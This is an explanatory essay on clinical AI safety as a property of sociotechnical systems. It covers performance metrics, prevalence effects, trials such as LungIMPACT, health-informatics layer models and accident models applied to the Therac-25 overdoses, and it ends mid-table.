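# Clinical AI as part of a sociotechnical system: how failures spread and how safety is assured

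## Why a clinical AI tool cannot be judged on its own

Clinical AI is software that turns patient data, such as blood results, an X-ray or a recorded conversation, into output that a clinician or health service can act on. Prediction tools estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate or return to hospital. Image readers mark suspected abnormalities on scans and X-rays. Advice tools, many of which now run on large language models (systems that answer questions in ordinary prose), suggest diagnoses, tests or treatments. These are all forms of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or advice about a patient. Newer tools write notes. The best known are AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical record.

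Clinical AI tools are now common. In the United States, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict the course or risks of inpatients, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on another survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy.

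Most clinical AI affects patients through other people. A warning that a patient is deteriorating helps only if a nurse sees and believes it and a doctor is free to come. A sociotechnical system is the technology together with the people, tasks, organisation and rules through which it has its effects. Much of the testing, however, covers the software alone, which raises the question of how much a hospital can infer from a good result about the safety of its patients.

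### What the usual measures measure

Many tools first produce a probability or a score. Someone then sets a decision threshold, and only patients above it get an alarm, a scan or an operation. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A clinician looking at an alarm needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of the tool's positive results that are correct.

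The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. If a well-calibrated tool assigns a 20% risk to each of a hundred patients, about twenty of them should turn out to have the condition.

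A tool can do well on one measure of performance and badly on another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation study of 894 women, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the women would still be ranked in the same order, but the model would advise a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

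The right decision threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is in a particular service, which no statistic on the model measures. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. They would therefore accept up to 19 false positives per true positive at the lowest threshold and 1.5 at the highest. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value makes a model "useful", and that even good ranking and good calibration together do not justify using it to guide decisions.

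### From an output to a patient

A wrong output harms nobody until someone acts on it or fails to act. A radiologist may dismiss a false mark on an X-ray within seconds, or the mark may lead to a scan, a biopsy and weeks of worry, and use up an appointment that another patient needed. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) contrast this with cases where the output is right but care still suffers. A correct recommendation can do harm if its threshold sends a clinic more patients than it can see, if the screen encourages people to rely on the recommendation in the wrong way, or if the staff who have to check it lack the time and authority. It can also arrive too late to change anything.

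The accuracy of a clinical AI tool is not enough to predict whether it will harm patients, or how much, because harm also depends on what happens between its output and the patient. Ignoring this leads people to count every technical failure as an injury and to assume that every correct output is safe.

In the LungIMPACT trial, AI software sped up the reporting of chest X-rays but did not detectably speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff experience that ran alongside the trial, reports that earlier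 tests had shown the tool to have high sensitivity and specificity. Prioritization cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance. The trial therefore showed no clear benefit beyond faster reporting, which is less serious than harm to patients. It tested only the change in queueing, since radiologists could see the software's marks on all days.

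An AI advice tool can reach an acceptable diagnosis and still make unsafe decisions along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital to seven AI systems, releasing at each point only the evidence that clinicians could have had by then. A language model rated every decision for potential harm, and physicians rated a sample so that the rates could be corrected to their standard. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. In most of the failures, the system omitted an urgent action or settled on a diagnosis too early. The systems ranked differently on final accuracy than on the safety of their decisions. On two other sets of cases, tested with fewer systems, the 55.2% figure was instead 76.2% and 39.6%,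 so it depends heavily on the cases. No patient received any of this advice, and a doctor at the bedside might have stopped much of it.

Chen and colleagues counted hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Harm is an injury, dangerous delay, unfair denial of care or other loss to a patient. A near miss falls between the two. It is a failure that could have harmed a patient but did not, either because someone caught it or because it happened not to matter.

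A layer is one level of the sociotechnical system, such as the data, the model, the interface, the clinician, the organisation or the regulator. A hazard spreads through a cascade, in which a failure in one layer causes a failure in another or makes one more likely. Suppose a laboratory changes the units in which it reports a blood result. The model wrongly classifies the new numbers as signs of illness, and the ward gets three times its usual number of alarms. A nurse who has already checked a dozen false alarms waits until after a break to check the thirteenth, which is real. Only this delay directly affects a patient, and testing the model on last year's data, which used the old units, would have shown nothing wrong.

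### One tool, two populations

Where a clinical AI tool is used affects how far its results can be trusted, even when nothing malfunctions. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients, would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 90 if 10% of them had the condition. If only 1% had it, the tool would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 99.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
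|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 80 | 8 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| All alarms | 170 | 107 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7.5% |
| Alarms to check per patient found | 2.1 | 13.4 |

The model has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC in both populations, but nearly half of its alarms are true in the first and fewer than one in ten are true in the second. If a nurse needs fifteen minutes to check an alarm, finding one sick patient takes about half an hour in the first population and well over three hours in the second.

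The difference can decide whether the tool is worth having. Suppose finding one sick patient is worth nine times the harm of one false alarm, the weighting behind the 10% threshold for ADNEX. At 10% prevalence, 80 true alarms minus a ninth of the 90 false alarms leaves a balance of 70. At 1% prevalence, 8 true alarms minus a ninth of the 99 false alarms leaves minus 3, so under that weighting the service would do better with no alarms.

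Sensitivity and specificity can change when a tool moves to a new setting, although the calculation holds them constant and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. Applied to the example, this would raise specificity in the lower-prevalence setting to between 91% and 94.5%. False alarms would drop from 99 to between 54 and 90, and the positive predictive value would still be between 8% and 13%. At the favourable end of that range, benefit would again slightly outweigh harm. The broad result therefore holds,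 but to find out whether the tool would do more good than harm at its own site, a hospital has to test it on its own patients and data, which is called local validation.

In practice, clinical AI tools often look for conditions that few patients have. In LungIMPACT, 0.6% of the X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. Expert reviewers checked most of the X-rays on which the software and the radiology report disagreed, and judged 11,284 of the software's "opacity" marks (cloudy areas in the lung) to be false. Staff told the investigators that they could dismiss most false marks quickly. How much work a false alarm creates depends on who receives it and how well they know the tool.

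### Safety as an emergent property

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as what safety engineers call an emergent property, meaning one that is simple to describe for the whole system but unwieldy to describe in terms of its parts. In the example, "too many alarms for this clinic" is a simple description of the whole system. It relates an alarm rate to a patient population and a number of nurses, so inspecting the model alone would not reveal the problem. The title echoes Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for habitually blaming crashes on careless drivers and asked how cars behaved where people used them.

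Component testing checks a part against its specification under assumed conditions, but accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification, because of how the parts interact. Accident models in safety engineering start from this point. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem needed no further evidence because it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and fatal crashes followed.

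Medicine offers a milder example. Researchers at Google built a system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists did in a retrospective test. That result depended on good photographs. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from CIEHF, the British professional body for ergonomics, reports that poor lighting spoiled many photographs in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected images that human readers could still use, so staff repeatedly retook them, and patients waited or were referred unnecessarily.

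Tests of a model also leave out the organisation. Kroll and colleagues list rushed schedules, incentives to release a product and a dislike of bad news among the conditions that came before past disasters. They question the use of a safety benchmark if managers release a product that has failed it. They also say that developers often hand the remaining risk to the user. When a chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine, the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch the error, whether or not she had the information to do so.

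The argument rests on cases chosen because they ended in disaster, most of them from outside medicine. They show that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is sound, but we can't tell from them how often this happens in hospitals.

### How far the argument goes

Accuracy still matters. Kroll and colleagues call good component properties necessary, and a better model removes some hazards. In the example above, raising specificity from 90% to 99% at 1% prevalence would cut the false alarms from 99 to about 10 and increase the positive predictive value to 45%, a larger improvement than most changes to staffing or screen design could achieve.

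A change in how language models are used can make them more accurate without making them safer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 34 models answered 200 radiology questions under six conditions. When the models also received a clinician's short explanation supporting the right answer, mean accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors, which could lead to serious harm or mismanagement, fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. No hospital could reproduce this condition, because the clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations. In a more realistic comparison, replacing a single search of a reference site with a multi-step search raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%. Across the whole experiment, the condition of use accounted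 for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family for 8%.

A sensible response is to set a minimum standard for the model and still test the product built around it. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against current Australian clinical policy, proposes treating the model as an "ingredient" with its own safety standard, such as a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident wrong answers. In the same tests, a model's score changed by up to 36 points depending on whether the software supplied the relevant rule. An ingredient standard would therefore screen out bad models, but passing it would not certify the product that uses the model.

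A harder objection is that the systems view explains too much. *Unsafe at any AUC* defines an AI system to include data pipelines, staff, incentives, cultural beliefs and political and economic forces, and acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is hard to define firmly. It also accepts that nobody can prove a system absolutely safe, since a period without accidents does not show that the danger was absent. An analyst who takes this view can find a cultural cause behind any accident and attribute any quiet year to luck, which gives a hospital manager no guidance on what to do.

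The objection holds against the slogan, but it loses its force once a systems claim names a pathway in which a specific flaw in one layer changes a specific person's action, which delays or alters treatment, and each step can be measured. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such a pathway in five stages: an underlying weakness (in the data, for instance), the AI's output, the staff's response, a changed decision, and harm. They propose measures for each stage, such as how often clinicians follow wrong advice, or waiting times after a threshold changes. They say that nobody has yet validated the scheme in practice and that few safeguards have evidence of reducing harm to patients, though they take a trial in Kenyan primary care as proof that following a pathway through in this way is feasible.

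The lung cancer trials show that claims about a care pathway can succeed or fail when tested. The earlier trial, radioX, reported in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), tested the claim that immediate reporting by a radiographer, with a direct route to a same-day CT scan, would speed up diagnosis. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the study included only 49 cancers. LungIMPACT tested a related claim, that moving an X-ray up the queue would be enough, and this claim failed at the second link. The LungIMPACT investigators suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the follow-up tests. This is also a systems explanation, but it is still untested, and it especially needs testing because radioX worked under similar constraints. The investigators suggest a remedy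 that would test it, in which every flag prompts an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of follow-up investigations.

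## How health informatics divides the system into layers

To find where a care pathway fails, investigators must decide which parts of it to examine. Researchers in health informatics, the study of how health services record, share and use information, have built several models for dividing it up. Some predate today's clinical AI, while the newest dates from September 2026. These models divide the same hospital in different ways, so the choice of model affects which causes an investigator looks for.

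An invented example makes the differences easier to see. At 2 a.m. a prediction tool correctly warns that a patient on a surgical ward is deteriorating. The hospital's software sends the alert to the phone of the nurse assigned to the patient at the start of the shift. But a manager moved her to a short-staffed ward at midnight, and nobody updated the software's list of which nurse was looking after which patient. She opens the alert, wrongly assumes that her replacement has received it too, and goes back to her new patients. No doctor sees the patient until 5 a.m., and by then he needs intensive care that earlier treatment would have avoided.

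### An inventory of the parts

*A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology* (Sittig and Singh, 2010) distinguishes eight dimensions of health software and its surroundings. Each dimension suggests a different question about the invented event.

| Dimension | What it covers | Question about the event |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Equipment and programs that run clinical applications | Did the alert software draw on the live staff roster? |
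| Clinical content | The text, numbers and images in those applications | Did the alert give the patient's ward and the reason for concern? |
| Human–computer interface | Everything users can see, touch or hear | Could the nurse see who else had received it? |
| People | Everyone who deals with the system, from developers to patients | Did she know what to do with an alert about a former patient? |
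| Workflow and communication | The steps that get care tasks done | Who takes over alerts when a nurse changes wards? |
| Internal organisational features | Policies, procedures and culture | Did managers have to update the list when they moved staff? |
| External rules and regulations | Requirements from outside the organisation | Did any rule oblige the hospital to test the delivery of alerts? |
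| Measurement and monitoring | Tracking of intended and unintended effects | Did anyone count alerts that led to no bedside check? |

The order of the rows has no meaning, because Sittig and Singh regard the dimensions as interdependent and do not sequence or rank them. One fault can therefore belong in several rows. The outdated staff list, for example, is a software fault, but it is also a gap in the workflow and in the hospital's policy on moving staff. An investigator who works through all eight questions is unlikely to stop at blaming the nurse, but her answers will not show which fault came first or which repair would have prevented the delay.

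Measurement is a separate dimension because the models that researchers had previously borrowed, including the Swiss cheese model of accidents, did not include routine collection of data on how a system performs. The developers of the eight dimensions also applied them in practice. *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, a study protocol, describes a plan to develop guides that hospitals can use to assess the riskiest parts of their electronic records, and then to test them at selected sites.

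In 2015 the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera proposed a simpler division into strict layers, each inside the next. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) adapts it, placing an algorithm inside a computer program, the program inside the interaction between person and computer, and all of these inside the sociotechnical system. An investigator of the invented event would start at the centre and work outwards. The algorithm was right. The program ran as written but used an old list. In the interaction layer, the screen did not show the nurse that she was the only recipient. The staffing change that made this matter belongs to the outermost layer.

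The nested layers show how little of the system a test of the algorithm covers. Susanto and colleagues describe an AI tool that tells two types of stroke apart and did well at deciding which patients should travel by air ambulance. In a region without emergency helicopters, the tool would make almost no difference to care, although its inner layers would be the same. But the outermost layer is not subdivided, so it groups together the ward, the hospital and the regulator, along with most of the causes of the invented event.

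### How work shapes outcomes

SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, adds a direction of influence, from the work system to the processes of care and then to outcomes. *SEIPS 3.0* (Carayon, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) traces the model to a 2006 paper that joined an existing model of work to Avedis Donabedian's division of health-care quality into structure, process and outcome. The work system has a person at its centre, surrounded by tasks, tools and technology, the organisation and the environment. Outcomes include patient safety and staff burnout and stress.

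The original team struggled to agree on what a process was. Its engineers thought of it as something that turns inputs into outputs, while its health scientists preferred Donabedian's "what is actually done in giving and receiving care". The difference matters in the invented event. The hospital's official procedure turns a high risk score into a bedside check within minutes, but staff did something different at 2 a.m. An analyst who charted only the procedure would find nothing wrong with it.

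*SEIPS 2.0* (Holden, Carayon and Gurses, 2013) added the concepts of configuration, engagement and adaptation. Configuration is the combination of people, tasks, tools and conditions that affects the work at a given moment. Engagement concerns whether clinicians, patients or families do the work, separately or together. Adaptation is how people and organisations change their work in response to what happens. In the invented event, the configuration changed at midnight while the software kept using the old one. If the ward's nurses then began phoning one another about every alert, that would be an adaptation, and it would take time from other patients. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference and work system explorer* (2022) also treats work systems and processes as constantly adapting.

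The third version follows the patient's whole journey through a series of work systems, such as a clinic, a hospital and a home. Carayon and colleagues wanted to capture coordination problems between these systems, since older Americans covered by the public Medicare programme see seven physicians on average. Each local work system sits inside an organisation, which sits inside a wider environment of regulators and insurers. This version adds time, but an analyst would need to apply it to the invented event with some care. The patient stayed in the same bed and the nurse moved, so an analyst who followed only the patient could miss the one transition that mattered.

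The arrow from work system to process also doesn't show that the work system comes first and causes the process, because Carayon and colleagues describe the two as different perspectives on the work that people do. An analyst still has to establish which change led to which.

Several researchers have applied SEIPS to AI. Salwei and Carayon used it in 2022 to argue that an AI tool can become part of clinical work only if it fits the work system that receives it. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a study protocol, applies SEIPS 2.0 to a real tool much like the invented one. The investigators treat the prediction model and the staff's response to it as a single work system. They plan to measure whether this system improves patients' outcomes, describe how the hospital implements it, and identify which of its emergent properties account for the result.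 They chose a stepped wedge design, in which groups start using the tool at different times and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

The US National Academies adapted SEIPS to diagnosis, and according to *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, their version uses accuracy, timeliness and communication to measure performance. The invented alert would meet the accuracy measure but fail on timeliness and communication.

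*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) uses SEIPS to argue that accuracy alone is also not enough to judge AI that sorts patients by urgency in general practice. It cites a review of 22 studies, 19 of which used data from real patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three were from primary care and relied on written cases or interviews. The argument is plausible, but those studies cannot show how often the interactions between software, staff and workload in a general practice delay a patient's care.

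### Where the risks come from

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, built his model from an accident. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae analysed 48 documents about the crash, including federal investigation reports, Uber's safety reviews and press articles, and sorted what had gone wrong into five sources of risk:

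- **Structural** risk arises from the way parts depend on one another. Each time the car's software reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path.
- **Organisational** risk arises from how people staff, supervise and govern the work. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- **Technological** risk arises from what the equipment can and cannot do. The software waited a second before reacting to an emergency, in case it was a false alarm.
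- **Epistemic** risk arises from gaps and errors in what people know about the system. Several serious near misses reportedly went unreviewed for days.
- **Cultural** risk arises from shared values, beliefs and habits. The company assumed that an operator could stay alert for long periods. The operator in the crash was looking away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving.

Macrae names 24 more specific patterns within the five sources, and several would fit the invented event. He calls reliance on constant human attention a "vigilance dependency", and the hospital had one because the patient's rescue depended on a single nurse's phone. "Invisible automation" describes a lack of insight into what an automated system is doing, and here the replacement nurse had no way of knowing that an alert existed. An investigator would also ask whether earlier alerts had gone astray without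 anyone reviewing them, and whether managers assumed that every alert sent was received.

The sources of risk can reinforce one another. At Uber, pressure to record more miles of automated driving reportedly contributed to the decision to use one operator, which left fewer people watching the road. A hospital under pressure to fill every shift might move nurses at short notice and leave the lists for later. Macrae's model is better than an inventory of parts at explaining why such weaknesses persist. It does not put them in order, though one of its patterns, the "failure cascade", describes linked failures that follow one another too fast for anyone to step in.

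Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case, from outside medicine. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later applied it to AI in health care and added patterns of resilience that may counter the risks. The nurse in the invented example could have provided some resilience by phoning her old ward.

### Following one weakness to the patient

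In September 2026, Sebin and Karaman Sebin proposed a five-stage pathway that traces a single weakness to any harm it causes. Each stage has a control point, where someone measures what is happening and is responsible for responding. The table gives some of their examples.

| Control point | Example indicator | Responsible party | Example response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying weakness | Missing data | Developer or data steward, with a clinical owner | Hold deployment and correct the data |
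| AI behaviour | Accuracy at the site, including errors by patient group | Developer or model owner, with the hospital | Restrict use or return to an earlier version |
| Staff response and workflow | Outputs that nobody has resolved | Workflow owner, with human-factors and clinical leaders | Clarify roles or redesign the alerts |
| Decision and its effects | Waiting times | The clinical service, with operations and safety staff | Change the threshold or add capacity |
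| Harm | Harm and near misses per exposure | Safety or AI governance team, system owner and developer | Contain, report and correct the problem, or withdraw the tool |

The final indicator needs a count of how often patients were exposed to the tool, because the number of near misses alone doesn't show the rate. Three near misses in 300 uses is a rate of 1%, while three in 30,000 is 0.01%.

In the invented event the AI works correctly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The problem appears at the third control point as an unresolved output, which the pathway assigns to the workflow owner. Whether the hospital detects it depends on how it defines "unresolved". The nurse opened the alert, so a count of unopened alerts would miss the event, but a count of alerts with no bedside check within fifteen minutes would catch it, perhaps in time to send another nurse.

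The first control point has a gap here. Sebin and Karaman Sebin's examples of underlying weaknesses come mainly from the model's targets, data, design and software, and they make the developer or a data steward responsible, along with a clinical owner. The model never used the staff list, which only determined who received its output, so perhaps none of these people knew that the list mattered. A hospital could close the gap by checking the data used to route alerts as carefully as the data used to generate them.

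The pathway has five stages, but its designers expect real events to branch, repeat stages or skip them. They also let each hospital set its own numerical limits, because an acceptable rate of errors or delays depends on the patients, the staffing and the available alternatives. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the pathway and respond differently to the same number of unresolved alerts.

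### What an analyst would find and miss

| Model | What an analyst would find | What an analyst could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sittig and Singh | Linked faults in software, workflow and policy | Which fault came first or mattered most |
| SEIPS | A change in staffing that altered the process and delayed care | Whether the AI's output was right, since it is one tool among many |
| Coiera | A correct algorithm inside a system that misdirected its output | Differences between ward, hospital and regulator |
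| Macrae | Reliance on one recipient, and the pressures and beliefs behind it | The order of events that night |
| Sebin and Karaman Sebin | The stage at which the response failed, and who was responsible for it | Why managers moved staff without updating the list |

All five models allow for interaction between parts, but in different ways. The links between the eight dimensions have no direction, and Coiera's layers show what contains what. Macrae describes how pressures and weaknesses strengthen one another. Only SEIPS and the 2026 pathway have a set direction, from conditions to consequences. SEIPS also includes feedback from outcomes to the work system, and its third version covers a patient's whole journey. The pathway covers a narrower stretch in more detail, with separate stages for the AI's output and the human response.

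For the invented event, an investigator would do well to start with the pathway, because it leads quickly to the unanswered alert and to a person who can act. The pathway would not show why the staff list was out of date. SEIPS or Macrae's five sources would be more useful for that, and she could finally use the eight dimensions to check for anything she had missed.

### Whether the models predict failures

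Much of the support for these models comes from their use. Sittig and Singh report that their model helped people understand and improve health software in practice. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, a review, describes wide use of SEIPS to study electronic records, infusion pumps and remote intensive care. Such wide use suggests that investigators find a model helpful, but does not establish that they can use it to predict where the next failure will occur.

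People most often use SEIPS to work backwards from an unwanted outcome, according to *Using SEIPS to focus codesign for improved Emergency Department care*, a study from three Australian hospitals. An analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find something in the work system to connect with it. The Australian researchers instead started from the outcomes patients and staff wanted and looked for the parts of the work system to change.

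SEIPS can also guide an assessment before a tool goes live. In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, researchers at Asan Medical Center used SEIPS to study what staff expected from a machine-learning tool that recommends how much blood to order for chest surgery. The staff had to imagine that the tool was already part of the hospital's record system. Comparing such expectations with the problems that later occur, including those nobody foresaw, would test SEIPS.

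The 2026 pathway has not yet been validated prospectively, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose the studies behind it to illustrate its stages, without a systematic search of the literature. To validate it, hospitals would have to set limits before a tool went live, record each time an indicator crossed one, and find out whether harm or near misses then became more common and whether responding at that point prevented harm. Other frameworks need such tests too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in health-care organisations, many of which had limited real-world applicability.

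Analysts may also classify the same event differently, because the categories overlap, sometimes within a single paper. Macrae uses the car's one-second delay as an example of both a structural pattern, because it let a small disruption grow, and a technological one, because it muted a warning. Both readings are reasonable, so two analysts who had to choose one could easily disagree. With the eight dimensions, one analyst might file the invented event under people and another under software. The first would probably recommend training for nurses, and the second a link to the live roster.

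The analysts' professions may also matter. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* is an observational hospital study of differences in how the two groups perceive such errors. A separate test is needed to show whether trained analysts disagree when they apply one model to the same case notes.

Researchers usually express the result of such a test as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose two analysts sort 100 events into "human" and "technical" and agree on 70. If each puts half the events in each category, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level of agreement, one hospital might report more "human" failures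 than its neighbour only because different analysts sorted the events.

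## How safety engineers explain accidents

Many of the health informatics models draw on older work by safety engineers, who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Four of their accounts are widely used. James Reason explained an accident as the result of gaps in several defences lining up, and Jens Rasmussen as the product of decisions at every level from government to equipment. Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. Erik Hollnagel looks for ordinary variations in work that combine to cause an accident. The four accounts can be compared on a well-documented series of radiation overdoses in the 1980s.

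### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). For shallow tumours, the machine used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which hit a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target and its filter in place, it hit the patient directly.

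The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block the beam when something is out of position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the entry and was ready to treat within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software fault made it ignore changes entered during most of that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

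The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which normally meant a minor problem. It also showed a dose of only 6 units of the 202 requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose detectors. The operator's manual did not explain the code. Operators were used to such messages, and at another clinic the machine averaged 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck him again as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later. In April the same fault killed a second patient at the centre.

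AECL had already received warnings. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a third suspected overdose, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

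The sixth overdose, also at Yakima, was caused by a different software fault. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator apparently pressed a button when the counter was at zero, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

### Defences with holes

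*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that Reason, a British psychologist, and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the first version of Reason's model on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall sketched overlapping planes for the successive defences of a power station, and Reason added holes to them. Another colleague, Rob Lee, later suggested comparing the model to Swiss cheese.

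*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely does damage, but an accident can happen when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are flaws that designers and managers have built in, often years earlier. Reason had earlier compared latent conditions to dormant germs in a body. He argued that safety staff should concentrate on these conditions because they can be found before an accident, while active failures are hard to predict.

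At Tyler, the operator's decision to press "P" was an active failure. The unexplained error code, the missing interlocks and the broken audio monitor were latent conditions. The Therac-20 shows how much one more layer of protection can matter. It had the same software fault, but its hardware stopped the beam when the fault occurred, so the fault was only a nuisance. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited the settings.

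Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. In the Therac-25, for example, the overdose itself disabled the dose detectors that should have revealed it. One failure caused the other, so multiplying their separate probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk.

Reason's writing is less open to this criticism than his picture. He thought one management decision, such as a cut in training or maintenance, could weaken several defences, and that people higher in an organisation could create more latent conditions. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model partly on these grounds and partly because high-risk industries still use it. The model's continued use is a weak argument for it, since a model can be popular without being right. Most people know only the picture, and even health-care safety professionals differ considerably over what its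 slices, holes and arrow mean. The picture also does not show which decisions led to which holes.

### From government to equipment

In 1997, the Danish engineer Rasmussen described a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators, companies, managers and staff down to the work itself. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down it, and reports of what is happening pass up. People at every level are under pressure to save money and effort, so working practices tend to drift towards the limit of what is safe. Each group sees only its own part, so nobody may notice how close the whole system has come to that limit.

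An AcciMap is a diagram that maps one accident onto this hierarchy. The analyst gives each level a row, places decisions and events in the rows, and draws arrows from each to whatever it influenced. The table gives one example from each level for the Therac-25.

| Level | Decision or event | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government | US rules did not require hospitals to report injuries from medical devices | Regulators depended on manufacturers for information |
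| Regulator | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only notification before sale, the route for devices similar to existing ones | AECL could sell the machine without the fuller approval process |
| Company | AECL apparently had no system for following up suspected accidents | Hospitals did not learn of one another's injured patients |
| Technical management | Designers replaced hardware interlocks with software checks | One software fault could expose a patient to the full beam |
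| Staff | Operators came to treat fault messages as routine | The Tyler operator restarted the treatment |
| Equipment | The detectors showed a low dose | The operator had no sign of an overdose |

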